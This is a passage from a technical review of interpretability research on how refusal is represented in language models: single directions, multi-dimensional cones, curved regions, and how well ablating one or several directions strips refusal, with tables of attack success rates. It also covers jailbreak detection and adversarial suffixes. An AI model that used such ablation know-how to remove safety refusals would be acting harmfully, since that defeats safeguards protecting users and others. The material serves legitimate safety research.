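The low similarity between the two directions could reflect the different token positions, and steering harmless prompts along either direction makes a model refuse. Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a test in which the two should have opposite effects. They followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. When the instruction was harmless, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to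 "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's assessment of the request and the refusal direction does not.

The conclusion about the harmfulness direction is well supported, but the conclusion about the refusal direction is less so. "No" is both the answer for a harmless request and a word typical of refusals. If the refusal direction makes negative words more likely, it would keep the answer at "No" even if it also made the request seem more harmful. Swapping the two answer words would help settle this. In a discussion of the online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that saying "No" to a question is not declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words associated with refusal.

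The separation is useful to defenders because a model that stops refusing can still represent a request as harmful. Some jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal in Qwen2. It correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreak prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

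The two signals may also differ in number of dimensions. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that the directions for different kinds of harm in Olmo 3 7B never merge into one, although they occupy a shared space. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) finds that such directions span a low-rank subspace.

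### Refusal in reasoning models

An ordinary chat model has to start refusing or answering with its first word. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, so refusal can take shape later. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) studied this in four open-weight models. The researchers generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain, and scored every answer for compliance from 0 to 1. Fixing the chain made the scores more consistent. Their average standard deviation fell from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B, and from 0.212 to 0.108 in a distilled version of Llama (one trained to imitate a larger model's output).

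Part of this drop is expected, because five answers tend to show less spread than 25. Individual prompts give clearer evidence. For one prompt, the distilled Llama refused every time after three of its chains and complied every time after the other two. On prompts like this, the first sentence of the chain often determined the outcome, and two openings with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite results. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome emerged more gradually.

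Yamaguchi and colleagues also estimated one refusal direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the chain of thought. The two directions generally had low similarity, which the researchers take as a sign that several directions contribute to refusal. But the estimates come from different kinds of text and differently selected examples, so they could differ even if the mechanism were the same.

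Ablation again gives a better test. On 487 prompts, the four models originally refused between 30% and 93%. Ablating either direction alone reduced this to about 10% or less in every model, with some loss of reasoning ability. If each direction were a separate trigger, the remaining one should still have caused refusal. The result better fits a sequence in which the state at the end of the prompt shapes the chain of thought, which then shapes the answer. Breaking either link is usually enough to prevent refusal, but not always. On 24 prompts that all four models had refused, average compliance after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and direction.

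### Different mechanisms or different prompts?

Two sets of prompts can give different directions just because their subjects differ. Joad and colleagues checked for this by having a language model label the subject of every prompt. Each of their 11 sets covered many of the 18 subjects, and politics and law appeared in all of them. This rules out the simplest explanation, that each direction stands for one subject, but the mix of subjects still varied between sets.

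They also rewrote prompts to call for a different kind of refusal on the same subject, then steered Gemma along directions built from the rewritten prompts. When safety prompts were rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals citing those limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewrites of safety prompts had no such effect. Rewriting non-safety prompts as safety prompts raised safety-based refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, an increase that could be due to chance. The starting figures come from the unsteered model, so the experiment does not show how directions built from the original prompts would have compared. The researchers conclude that the directions mainly reflect the reason for refusing, but only one of the six rewrites clearly supports this.

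The source of the prompts may also affect how similar two directions are. The safety direction from the benchmark CoCoNot had similarities of 0.72 and 0.69 with two non-safety directions from the same benchmark, but 0.66 with the safety direction from another benchmark, WildGuardMix. Prompts from one benchmark tend to share wording and format, and subtracting benign prompts from elsewhere does not remove these shared features. Maskey and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a classifier to tell over-refusals from refusals of harmful prompts. The classifier was highly accurate from the first layer, where it could probably rely on differences in wording.

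A pair of directions would be better evidence of separate mechanisms if ablating each one ended one kind of refusal and left most of the other kind intact. Joad and colleagues' detailed results for a fourth model, Qwen-1.8B, come close to this. Ablating the direction from ambiguous requests ended 51% of the refusals caused by missing abilities or information, but only 15% of those based on safety or content policy. Ablating the direction from crime prompts ended 84% of the safety and content-policy refusals, but also 44% of the others. Differences in topic or wording could explain why the two directions differ, but they less easily explain why ablating them ends different refusals. In this model, the two kinds of refusal seem to have partly separate triggers but share much of the mechanism that follows.

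## Does refusal occupy a space of several dimensions?

Different kinds of refusal seem to have partly separate triggers, so one direction may not account for all of them. Wollschläger and colleagues argue that even refusal of harmful requests, which one direction controls well, has several dimensions. They searched the residual stream for any direction that controls refusal, and then for whole regions made up of such directions, rather than comparing average activations from different sets of prompts.

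### Searching for a cone

Wollschläger and colleagues set two conditions for a refusal direction. The first, monotonic scaling, is that adding more of the direction makes refusal steadily more likely. The second, surgical ablation, is that deleting the direction ends refusal of harmful prompts without affecting responses to harmless ones. The search starts from a random direction, computes how far it falls short of these conditions, and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the shortfall. Training adjusts a model's weights in much the same way, but here the weights stay fixed and only the direction changes.

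Optimising a single direction did little to make ablation more effective. In seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, attack success after ablating the optimised direction was within 2.3 percentage points of that for the difference-in-means direction. Ablating the optimised direction lowered scores less on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. When the researchers subtracted the directions instead of ablating them, the optimised one gave higher attack success in five of the seven models. A poor estimate of the direction is therefore probably not the main reason some attacks still fail after the difference-in-means direction is ablated, at least in these models.

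To look for more dimensions, the researchers optimised several perpendicular directions of length one together, b₁ to b_N. They aimed for every mixture of these directions in non-negative proportions to meet both conditions. The mixtures form the refusal cone:

R = {Σλᵢbᵢ : λᵢ ≥ 0}, without the zero vector

In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂. In three, it is an eighth of the space. The coefficients λᵢ cannot be negative because the effects of directions mixed with opposite signs may cancel out. In the toy model that refuses whenever a + b exceeds 1, deleting any positive mixture of the two signals stopped the model from refusing the prompt with a = 0.8 and b = 0.7. But deleting the direction halfway between a and −b changes that prompt's values to a = 0.75 and b = 0.75, which still add up to 1.5, so the model still refuses.

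Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random and ablating them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They chose the number of dimensions before each search, then judged how well the resulting cone worked. If the search found no set of basis vectors that each controlled refusal, they kept the set whose sampled directions worked best. A reported five-dimensional cone may therefore contain directions that barely work. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became markedly less effective at five dimensions, and the researchers suggest that this model supports no more than four.

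### Why the weakest directions fade

In the Qwen 2.5 family, the weakest directions became much less effective as the cone gained dimensions, and this happened at fewer dimensions in smaller models. The basis vectors tend to fail first, because they form the edges of the cone. *The Geometry of Refusal in LLMs*, the project's web page at TUM, concludes that larger models have higher-dimensional cones. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that a wider residual stream leaves more room for distinct refusal directions. The stream has 5,120 numbers per token in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model. But even 1,536 dimensions allow 1,536 perpendicular directions, so a shortage of room cannot by itself explain why five are hard to find. Models of different sizes also differ in depth and may differ in how thoroughly they learned to refuse. Four models from one family are too few to separate these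 causes.

The weakest directions would also have less effect in higher-dimensional cones if refusal depended on only one direction, w. If harmful prompts raise the activation only along w, deleting a direction at an angle θ to w removes a share cos²θ of the harmful signal. For any set of perpendicular directions, these shares add up to at most 1. The weakest of N perpendicular basis vectors therefore removes at most 1/N of the signal, which is half in a two-dimensional cone and a fifth in a five-dimensional one.

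When researchers add a direction, the shift along w shrinks only with cos θ, which can be as high as 0.45 for the weakest of five basis vectors. The members of a cone that surrounds a single measured direction should therefore work better when added than when deleted. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in Qwen 2.5, where most directions from high-dimensional cones still induced refusal. The argument does not explain the effect of model size, since the limit of 1/N is the same at any width.

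Another experiment tested whether different directions in a cone have different effects. The researchers sampled several directions from the four-dimensional cone of Gemma 2 2B and kept the most successful one for each prompt. For comparison, they sampled the same number of answers from the model using a single optimised direction. The cone had higher attack success with few samples, but this advantage disappeared with many. Different directions therefore seem to work on partly different prompts.

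That too is compatible with one measured direction. Under the toy model's sum rule, deleting a ends refusal of a prompt at (1.2, 0) but not of one at (0, 1.2), and deleting b does the reverse. But refusal depends only on the sum, and deleting the direction that measures it, halfway between a and b, ends refusal of both prompts.

Winninger used a different method and had less success finding several directions that each control refusal. The method fits a flexible classifier to activations from harmful and harmless prompts, then extracts the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. In Qwen3-8B, adding the leading direction induced refusal. Adding the second induced refusal on some prompts but soon made the output nonsensical, and the other three had little or no effect.

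Deleting several of Winninger's directions together lowered refusal, so the subspace they span affects it. However, the directions do not form a cone, because most of them fail the monotonic scaling condition. Winninger does not know whether this reflects the true shape of the refusal subspace or an implementation mistake. Either way, removing a subspace can lower refusal even if some of its directions do not control refusal individually.

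### Perpendicular directions can still interact

If a cone does exist, its directions may or may not act through separate mechanisms. Being perpendicular is not enough to make them separate, though it can look that way at the moment of deletion. If r̂ and v̂ are perpendicular, then r̂ᵀv̂ = 0, and deleting v̂ leaves the extent of the activation along r̂ unchanged:

r̂ᵀ(x − v̂v̂ᵀx) = r̂ᵀx − (r̂ᵀv̂)(v̂ᵀx) = r̂ᵀx

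This equation describes one activation at one layer. The next layer computes its output from the altered activation. Suppose a unit in that layer's feed-forward network subtracts 0.5 from the signal along v̂ and, if the result is positive, adds it along r̂. On a prompt with 1.2 along v̂ and nothing along r̂, the unit adds 0.7 along r̂. If we delete v̂ first, the unit adds nothing. Deleting v̂ therefore also removes the signal along r̂ from the later layers.

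A purely linear layer could also carry the effect across. With a threshold like the one at 0.5, the size of the effect varies from prompt to prompt as well, so we cannot correct for it with one fixed set of axes.

Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. They optimised a refusal direction that was exactly perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. They then measured the cosine similarity between each direction and the activations at each layer on 128 harmful prompts. Ablating either direction weakened the expression of the other in later layers of Gemma 2 2B.

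They therefore proposed representational independence as a stricter standard. Two directions u and v are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer l in the set,

cos(xₗ, u) = cos(xₗ with v ablated, u)

and the same equation holds with u and v exchanged. The ablation applies at layer l and at all earlier layers, so the comparison includes any effect that has built up along the way. The researchers added a penalty to their search for departures from equality on harmful prompts. They left out the last layers, where the penalty would have constrained the model's output too much. The independence they achieved is therefore approximate, and they tested it on one kind of prompt.

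Cosine similarity with a direction can change even when the component along that direction does not. For the activation (3, 4), the cosine with the second axis is 0.8. Deleting the first component gives (0, 4), which raises the cosine to 1 although the second component is still 4. A literal reading of the definition would count this as dependence. The distortion should be small when the deleted component is a minor part of a vector with thousands of coordinates, but measuring the component itself would avoid the problem.

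With the penalty in place, the researchers still found a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B that hardly interacted with the difference-in-means direction. They then looked for further directions, each independent of the difference-in-means direction and of all those found earlier. Attack success was lower for later directions but stayed well above the level for random ones. They suggest that a model may have only a few independent refusal directions, or that the search may get harder with every added constraint.

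### Removing independent directions together

If independent directions carry different parts of refusal, removing several should have more effect than removing one. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B. Attack success rose with each independent direction they ablated, and with four or more it was higher than when they ablated only the difference-in-means direction. Gains were smaller beyond four directions. For comparison, they also combined difference-in-means directions from several layers, which did not help, presumably because those directions are nearly identical.

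The comparison makes it unlikely that the gain came just from deleting more dimensions. It also shows how much the difference-in-means direction captures, since it took four independent directions to outperform it.

The experiment does not establish Wollschläger and colleagues' conclusion that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. Representational independence concerns how strongly two signals appear in the activations, not what later layers do with them. If a and b in the toy model never affected each other, they would be representationally independent, apart from the quirk of the cosine, but under the sum rule both would still feed the same decision. Deleting both would lower the total more than deleting either one, so attack success would rise with the number of signals removed, as it did in Gemma.

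The signals seem more likely to add together to produce refusal than to trigger it separately. Each of the four directions was chosen so that ablating it would leave the difference-in-means signal in place. If that signal were enough on its own to cause refusal, as under the toy model's either-signal rule, the model should have kept refusing, but it answered at least as often as when the difference-in-means direction was ablated. However, the search enforced independence only between pairs of directions, so ablating all four at once may have weakened the difference-in-means signal.

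### Does the model use these directions?

A search through thousands of dimensions may find directions that change the output when edited but play no part in ordinary refusals.

Deleting random directions is a basic check. Winninger deleted up to ten from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and refusal did not change. In the 1.7B model, though, deleting random directions raised attack success from 22% to 45%, so the check matters most in small models. It also leaves much of the objection unanswered, because a random direction is a weak comparison for one found by a search aimed at ending refusal.

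Wollschläger and colleagues answer the objection with adversarial suffixes, which they trained both to elicit an agreeable reply and to suppress the first of their independent directions. The suffixes greatly reduced the expression of that direction in the model's activations, and 36% of the attacks succeeded, about the same share as when the researchers ablated the direction itself. Text alone can therefore move the model along this direction, so the direction does not lie in a region that no input can reach.

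Suffixes can suppress this direction, but that does not show that the model ordinarily uses it to refuse. The researchers trained the suffixes to do so, whereas the suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied suppressed the difference-in-means direction without being trained to. Training for an agreeable reply may also have weakened other refusal signals, so we cannot attribute the 36% to one direction. A better test would check whether natural variation along the direction predicts which unedited prompts the model refuses.

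All the directions were also found using the same target answers, which Wollschläger and colleagues name as a limitation. The model generated these answers with its difference-in-means direction ablated or added, so the search favoured directions that reproduce the effects of one already known. It could therefore miss mechanisms that produce a different sort of refusal, and refusal might have more dimensions than the search suggests. It could also favour directions that feed into the same final step, which would make the cone look more uniform than refusal is. Searching with varied targets, as the researchers propose, would help test both possibilities.

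*From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from refusal to simple factual statements and again found multi-dimensional cones, which control whether a model treats a statement as true or false. Many concepts may have this shape, or this type of search may tend to find cones wherever one good direction exists. Either way, a refusal cone is weak evidence that safety training built something unusually complex.

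A cone can be useful for monitoring refusal even if the model decides whether to refuse along a single direction, because the cone only has to change when refusal changes. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a defence that uses a low-dimensional cone from the original safety-trained model as a fixed reference. As developers fine-tune the model for another task, the method tracks how activations for harmful prompts move relative to that cone. It can also estimate a new cone from the fine-tuned model and compare the two.

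### What safety training adds

Besides optimisation, one can look for several dimensions by comparing a model before and after safety training to see which directions changed. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*. They trained the model further to refuse a variety of jailbreak prompts, with harmless prompts making up half the data. The average harmfulness score of its replies to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1.

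They then looked for a linear rule that turns each activation from before the training into the corresponding one from afterwards:

x_after ≈ Ax_before + c

If training had changed nothing, A would be the identity matrix I, so A − I describes the change. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into rank-one pieces and gives each a size, σ₁ for the largest, σ₂ for the next, and so on. Pan and colleagues define the effective rank as the smallest k for which

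(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ

where τ is the share of the change that the k pieces have to cover.

The change had low rank throughout the model. When the researchers trained the model to imitate refusals, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. When they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, the rank kept growing up to the last layer. They suspect that training on pairs leads to more varied replies.

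The largest piece at each layer, which the researchers call the dominant direction, predicted refusal well in later layers. Removing a late-layer dominant direction left the fine-tuned model unable to refuse. To interpret the smaller directions, they traced each one back to the words that activated it most. One responded to words that set up a hypothetical story, such as "Imagine" and "fictional", and worked against the dominant direction in a later layer. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks, and strengthened the dominant direction.

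These labels rest largely on the words highlighted in a handcrafted example, but the evidence is better for one small direction. It responded to prompts that combine an imaginary scene with a demand for a cheerful opening, a pattern typical of an automated jailbreak method called PAIR. Removing this direction ended the model's learned ability to refuse PAIR prompts but preserved its refusal of other attacks. This selective effect is hard to explain if all refusals depend on one direction from start to finish. It fits an explanation in which several detectors for particular kinds of prompt feed a common refusal signal.

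In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues suppressed most of the smaller directions but left the dominant one alone, and refusal fell. If the smaller directions affected refusal only by strengthening the dominant one, the activations of harmful prompts should have moved along it towards those of harmless prompts, but they moved the other way. The model may refuse only when its activation along the dominant direction lies within a certain range, or the edit may have disturbed the model more generally.

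This study also measured only how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned to refuse jailbreaks that had previously worked, which is narrower than refusal as a whole. The model already refused plainly harmful requests, and the researchers point out that features a model already has may not appear in the change from training. Their count leaves out c, the part of the change that is the same for every prompt. It also leaves out whatever the linear rule fails to fit, so this method could not have detected a nonlinear change.

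### A curved region

All these methods describe refusal with straight lines and flat spaces. Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* that harmful prompts may instead occupy a curved or irregular region, which no small set of directions describes well. They collected activations for harmful and harmless prompts from six small models in the Llama, Qwen and Bloom families. They then reduced the activations to a few dimensions using principal component analysis, which is linear, and t-SNE and UMAP, which can bend the space to keep neighbouring points together.

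The researchers scored how well the two groups separated on a scale where 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very strong separation. The best scores for each model ranged from −0.40 to −0.51 with principal component analysis, from −0.60 to −0.73 with t-SNE, and from −0.65 to −0.89 with UMAP. Some plots also showed smaller clusters among the harmful prompts. They conclude that refusal is non-linear and multi-dimensional.

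The scores do not establish this. Both t-SNE and UMAP pull neighbours together and tend to exaggerate the gaps between groups, so they can give better scores even when a flat boundary already divides the groups perfectly. The researchers also compared harmful with harmless prompts rather than refused with answered ones, and they did not intervene on the activations. In the smallest Qwen model, the linear method separated the groups best at the very first layer, where the separation is more likely to come from differences in wording than from a decision to refuse.

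Winninger's evidence comes from linear classifiers trained on the activations of Qwen3-8B. They were more than 95% accurate on a narrow, mostly English set of prompts, but did much worse on a set that covered more topics in four languages and paired each harmful prompt with a similarly worded harmless one. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, did better on the varied set, and Winninger takes the gap as a sign that the boundary in Qwen is not flat. But Llama Guard 3 was trained extensively for this task, which could explain the gap whatever the boundary's shape. The linear classifiers' poor results on the varied set do suggest that narrow prompt sets make refusal look simpler than it is.

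Wang and colleagues studied refusals produced by prompts that instruct the model to refuse. Ablating up to five directions had little effect on these refusals in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen2.5-3B it did change them, but the replies began to lose coherence when three or more directions were ablated. Wang and colleagues infer that this kind of refusal has a richer geometry. Another explanation is that they ablated the wrong directions. They computed the directions from the ends of complete refusals and complete answers, so these may represent text that already contains a refusal rather than the decision to write one.

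*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) provides the best evidence for a non-linear feature. Changing one curved coordinate controlled refusal in two models, whereas the same method restricted to a linear map had almost no effect. Difference-in-means directions also control refusal in these models, so the finding does not show that linear methods fail in general.

Saying that refusal is non-linear is different from saying that it is multi-dimensional. Suppose activations lie along a quarter of a circle, with harmless prompts at one end and the most clearly harmful at the other. The distance along the arc is enough to locate every prompt, so in that sense refusal has one dimension. But the arc curves through a plane, so deleting any one straight direction leaves some of the differences between the prompts in place. A model could therefore have a single refusal coordinate,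 and an editor who can only delete straight directions might still have to delete two.

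## Does removing several directions leave less refusal than removing one?

In most published comparisons, removing several directions leaves less refusal than removing one. The reported difference ranges from a few percentage points to more than 70. Much of that variation comes from which single direction the researchers used for comparison.

### The reported gains

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, compared removing two to seven directions with removing one on eight models. They assume that the activations of harmful prompts lie on a low-dimensional curved surface, which several closely related directions describe better than one average does. Their method places 16 points among these activations, each at the centre of a local group, and draws a direction to each point from the average harmless activation. With only one point, it would give roughly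 the difference-in-means direction.

They tested each model on 159 HarmBench requests with its default system prompt. They also tested two single directions, the difference-in-means direction and the best one that they found with the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | One direction, difference-in-means | One direction, optimised | Two directions | Best result with two to seven |
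|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 7.5% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.1% | 32.1% | 82.4% | 88.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 81.1% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen-14B | 74.8% | 45.9% | 75.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.1% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.0% | 76.1% | 89.3% | 96.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.9% | 91.8% | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to resist jailbreaks | 5.0% | 1.3% | 16.4% | 25.8% |

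Removing several directions worked better than removing one on every model, but the size of the gain varied widely. The gain over difference-in-means was 73 points on Llama-3-8B and 7 on Qwen-7B. In four of the eight models, removing a second direction added at most two successful prompts out of 159 compared with the better of the two single directions. Only Llama-2-7B's success rate kept climbing steeply as the researchers removed more directions.

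Winninger, who assumes that the boundary between harmful and harmless activations is curved, compared the difference-in-means direction with one, three and five directions drawn from a classifier:

| Model | Difference-in-means | Winninger, one | Winninger, three | Winninger, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
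| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

On Qwen3-8B, attack success rises from 7% with difference-in-means to 73% with Winninger's five directions. Part of that increase comes from the change of method, since Winninger's first direction alone reaches 20%. The increase from 20% to 73% is better evidence of the effect of using more directions.

The effect of removing five directions can depend heavily on how they are chosen. Other methods gave smaller gains on the same model. With Winninger's version of the cone method of Wollschläger and colleagues, the figure rose from 23% with one direction to 34% with five. With directions computed from prompts grouped by topic, it rose from 2% to 37%.

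Deleting random dimensions from the larger models left refusal unchanged, so the gains there depend on which dimensions are deleted. Winninger also deleted the later directions without the first, and attack success fell considerably. The later directions therefore add to the effect of the first but cannot replace it. This would happen if they carried smaller parts of refusal, but also if the first direction was slightly misplaced and deleting the later ones only removed what it had missed.

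### How good was the single direction?

The benefit of removing several directions depends on which single direction it is compared with. On Gemma-2-9B, Piras and colleagues' method gained 57 points over difference-in-means but less than 5 over one optimised direction. So if removing one direction works poorly, it may just be the wrong direction.

The optimised direction sometimes does worse than difference-in-means. On Qwen-14B it reached 46%, compared with 75%. Neither column of the first table therefore shows the best result a single direction can achieve.

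Piras and colleagues also searched more extensively for sets of several directions than for the single difference-in-means direction, which they chose from fewer candidates than Arditi and colleagues had. For the sets, they tried hundreds of combinations of their 16 candidates and kept the combination with the highest attack success on validation prompts. They ran four times as many trials for combinations of four or more directions as for combinations of two or three, so search effort increased with the number of directions.

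The results lack a comparison with the best single direction among the same 16 candidates. Finding it would have taken only 16 trials, and the comparison would have separated the effect of choosing directions well from that of removing several.

At least one of the baselines is also in doubt. Piras and colleagues measured 0% for difference-in-means on Llama-2-7B and say they could not reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues had reported. On Llama-3-8B they measured 15%, but Young cites work by Lei Yu, Virginie Do and colleagues in which ablating the refusal direction succeeded 53% of the time. Removing several directions would still have done better than these higher baselines on both models, but by a smaller margin.

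The strength of an edit, which is separate from its rank, also affects the result. *WRDO* (Evseev, Solodkin and colleagues, 2026) removed the difference-in-means direction from Qwen3-8B-Base at two strengths. Attack success, scored by the same judge, was 22% at the lower strength and 81% at the higher one. If removing five directions instead of one produced an increase that large, it would look like strong evidence for a refusal subspace.

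Evseev and colleagues also found that a better single direction could have the same effect as a stronger edit. They computed a direction from each harmful prompt and averaged the directions with learned weights. At the lower strength, this weighted average reached 83% to 94%, depending on the judge and on how they learned the weights. An unweighted average of the same directions reached only 8% to 32%.

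The weighted direction can differ between layers, so the complete edit may remove more than one dimension from the residual stream. Using different directions does not explain the gain, however, because the difference-in-means edit in this study also used a separate direction at each layer.

### Judges, prompts and system prompts

Evseev and colleagues scored every edit with three judge models. The weaker difference-in-means edit had an attack success rate of 11%, 22% or 44%, depending on the judge. For the unweighted average at the higher strength, the rate was about 90% with two judges and 0.2% with the third. A gap this large may come from a misprint, or the edited model may have written broken text that the judges scored differently.

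Winninger used a lenient judge and a strict one, which agreed on 84% of replies. Their disagreement is too small to explain the whole rise from 20% to 73% on Qwen3-8B, but it could account for some of the smaller differences, such as 77% versus 75% on Qwen2.5-7B.

Even the unedited models behaved differently in different studies. Piras and colleagues found that Qwen-7B, with its default system prompt, gave harmful answers to 43% of the HarmBench requests before any edit. Arditi and colleagues had found 7% for the same model and system prompt. A difference in prompt format or generation settings may explain the gap. Piras and colleagues report 81% after removing one direction and 88% after removing several, but their model was already answering many of the requests before the edits.

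The system prompt can affect the result more than removing extra directions does. Removing seven directions from Llama-2-7B gave an attack success rate of 59% with the default system prompt, while Arditi and colleagues reached 80% by removing one direction and using no system prompt. Experiments that keep the system prompt test an edit against both the model's refusal and the prompt's instructions.

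The two methods also used different prompts to find their directions. Winninger's own directions came from a multilingual set drawn partly from HarmBench, which also supplied the test prompts, so some test requests may have influenced the directions. The cone method used prompts from another benchmark, AdvBench, and Winninger fitted its directions with the model's reasoning turned off. The methods therefore differ in more than their geometry.

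Whether removing extra directions helps can depend on which ones are chosen. On Qwen2.5-3B, Wang and colleagues found that removing three or more directions made replies less coherent and lowered the success rate. On the same model, Piras and colleagues reached their highest success rate by removing five to seven. Wang and colleagues used directions that summarised the differences between harmful and harmless prompts, whereas Piras and colleagues kept combinations of directions that had worked on validation prompts.

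### One direction against four in the same models

Young provides the fairest comparison so far, although he designed the study to answer a different question. He edited ten models, in five pairs of an older and a newer release, and tested them on 972 harmful prompts that he had not used to find or select the edits. All the methods used the same prompts to find their edits, the same nominal number of trials and the same limit on how much an edit could change the model's first word on harmless prompts. One judge scored all the replies.

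Two of the edits each remove one direction. The plain edit removes the difference-in-means direction. The refined edit first subtracts that direction's overlap with the average harmless activation, then removes what remains and restores the weights to their original size. A third edit removes four directions, found with a variant of Piras and colleagues' method, and also restores the size of the weights. The fourth is a rank-50 edit that changes each matrix so that its outputs on harmful prompts resemble those on harmless ones, without assuming anything about the shape of refusal.

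The table gives residual refusal, so lower numbers mean more effective removal:

| Model | Unedited | One direction, plain | One direction, refined | Four directions | Rank 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8% | 47.4% | 3.9% | 42.7% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 74.3% | 14.0% | 38.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3% | 73.8% | 45.2% | 65.2% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 90.1% | 40.4% | 67.8% | 0.6% |
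| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2% | 33.5% | 3.6% | 27.3% | 13.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 68.3% | 65.0% | 41.7% | 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7% | 32.8% | 6.9% | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6% | 28.5% | 4.0% | 7.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 20.6% | 13.8% | 12.2% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5% | 54.6% | 18.0% | 21.9% | 18.9% |

Removing four directions left less refusal than the plain one-direction edit in all ten models, by about 20 points on average. This agrees with Piras and colleagues. But the four-direction edit left more refusal than the refined one-direction edit in seven of the ten models, and about 11 points more on average.

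The refined edit is closer to the four-direction edit than the plain edit is, because it also restores the size of the weights. The match is not exact, because the refined edit's direction has no overlap with harmless activations. Young notes that he searched a narrower range of options for the four-direction edit than Piras and colleagues had, so his results may understate what it can do. Giving each edit the same number of trials may also favour the simpler ones, since they have fewer quantities to tune. A one-direction version of the four-direction edit would make a cleaner comparison, but the study does not include one.

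Young repeated the search with a different random seed on the two smallest models, which have 4 and 7 billion parameters, and residual refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. He estimates from this that a difference between two single runs must exceed about 26 points to be distinguishable from run-to-run variation. Only two of the ten gaps between the refined one-direction edit and the four-direction edit are that large, on Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-4-31B, and in both cases the one-direction edit leaves less refusal. The estimate may not hold for the larger models.

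The advantage over the plain edit appears in every model, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seven-to-three split is much weaker evidence that the refined edit is better than the four-direction edit. So removing four directions had no consistent advantage over a carefully made one-direction edit.

One-direction edits also vary greatly. On the two small models, Young tested a third one-direction edit, whose direction was estimated from its effect on the model's later computation. It left 52.6% of refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 20.6% and 13.8% for the other two. In Qwen3.5-4B, it left 73.8%, compared with 54.6% and 18.0%. These gaps are far larger than those between the refined edit and the four-direction edit on the same models.

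The four Gemma and OLMo models rescale each block's output, so deleting a direction from their weights removes it only partly. When Young corrected the refined edit for this, residual refusal fell by 3 to 20 points. The largest drop was in Gemma-4-31B, where the correction also greatly lowered benchmark scores. He did not correct the four-direction edit.

The rank-50 edit left less refusal than the refined one-direction edit in five models and more in the other five. It left far less in two of the first five, Gemma-4-31B and Olmo-3.1-32B. The rank-50 edit also optimises a different objective from the directional edits, so rank alone may not explain those results.

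### Why a better result does not reveal the number of dimensions

Even if removing several directions reliably left less refusal than removing one, refusal might still be one-dimensional, because the span of several inaccurate directions can include the accurate one.

In a toy example, a model refuses whenever the first of two coordinates exceeds 0.5. The second coordinate represents something unrelated, such as the subject of the prompt. A harmful prompt is at (1, 0). A researcher has two poor estimates of the refusal direction, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Deleting the first leaves the prompt at (0.64, −0.48), and deleting the second leaves it at (0.64, 0.48), so the model refuses either way. Deleting both removes the whole plane, which leaves the prompt at (0, 0), and the model no longer refuses.

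The average of the two estimates is (0.6, 0), which points along the first coordinate. Deleting that one direction also ends refusal, so we can't conclude that refusal has two dimensions.

With more estimates, the same effect produces a gradual rise. Let q be the squared cosine between each estimate and the true direction, and suppose that the errors of the k estimates are all perpendicular to one another. Deleting all k then removes this share of the refusal signal:

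kq / (1 + (k − 1)q)

If q is 0.25, deleting one estimate removes 25% of the signal, deleting two removes 40%, deleting four removes 57% and deleting seven removes 70%. Each additional estimate removes less than the one before, much as in several published results, even though refusal in this example has only one dimension. Deleting the average of the estimates would remove the same share as deleting all of them.

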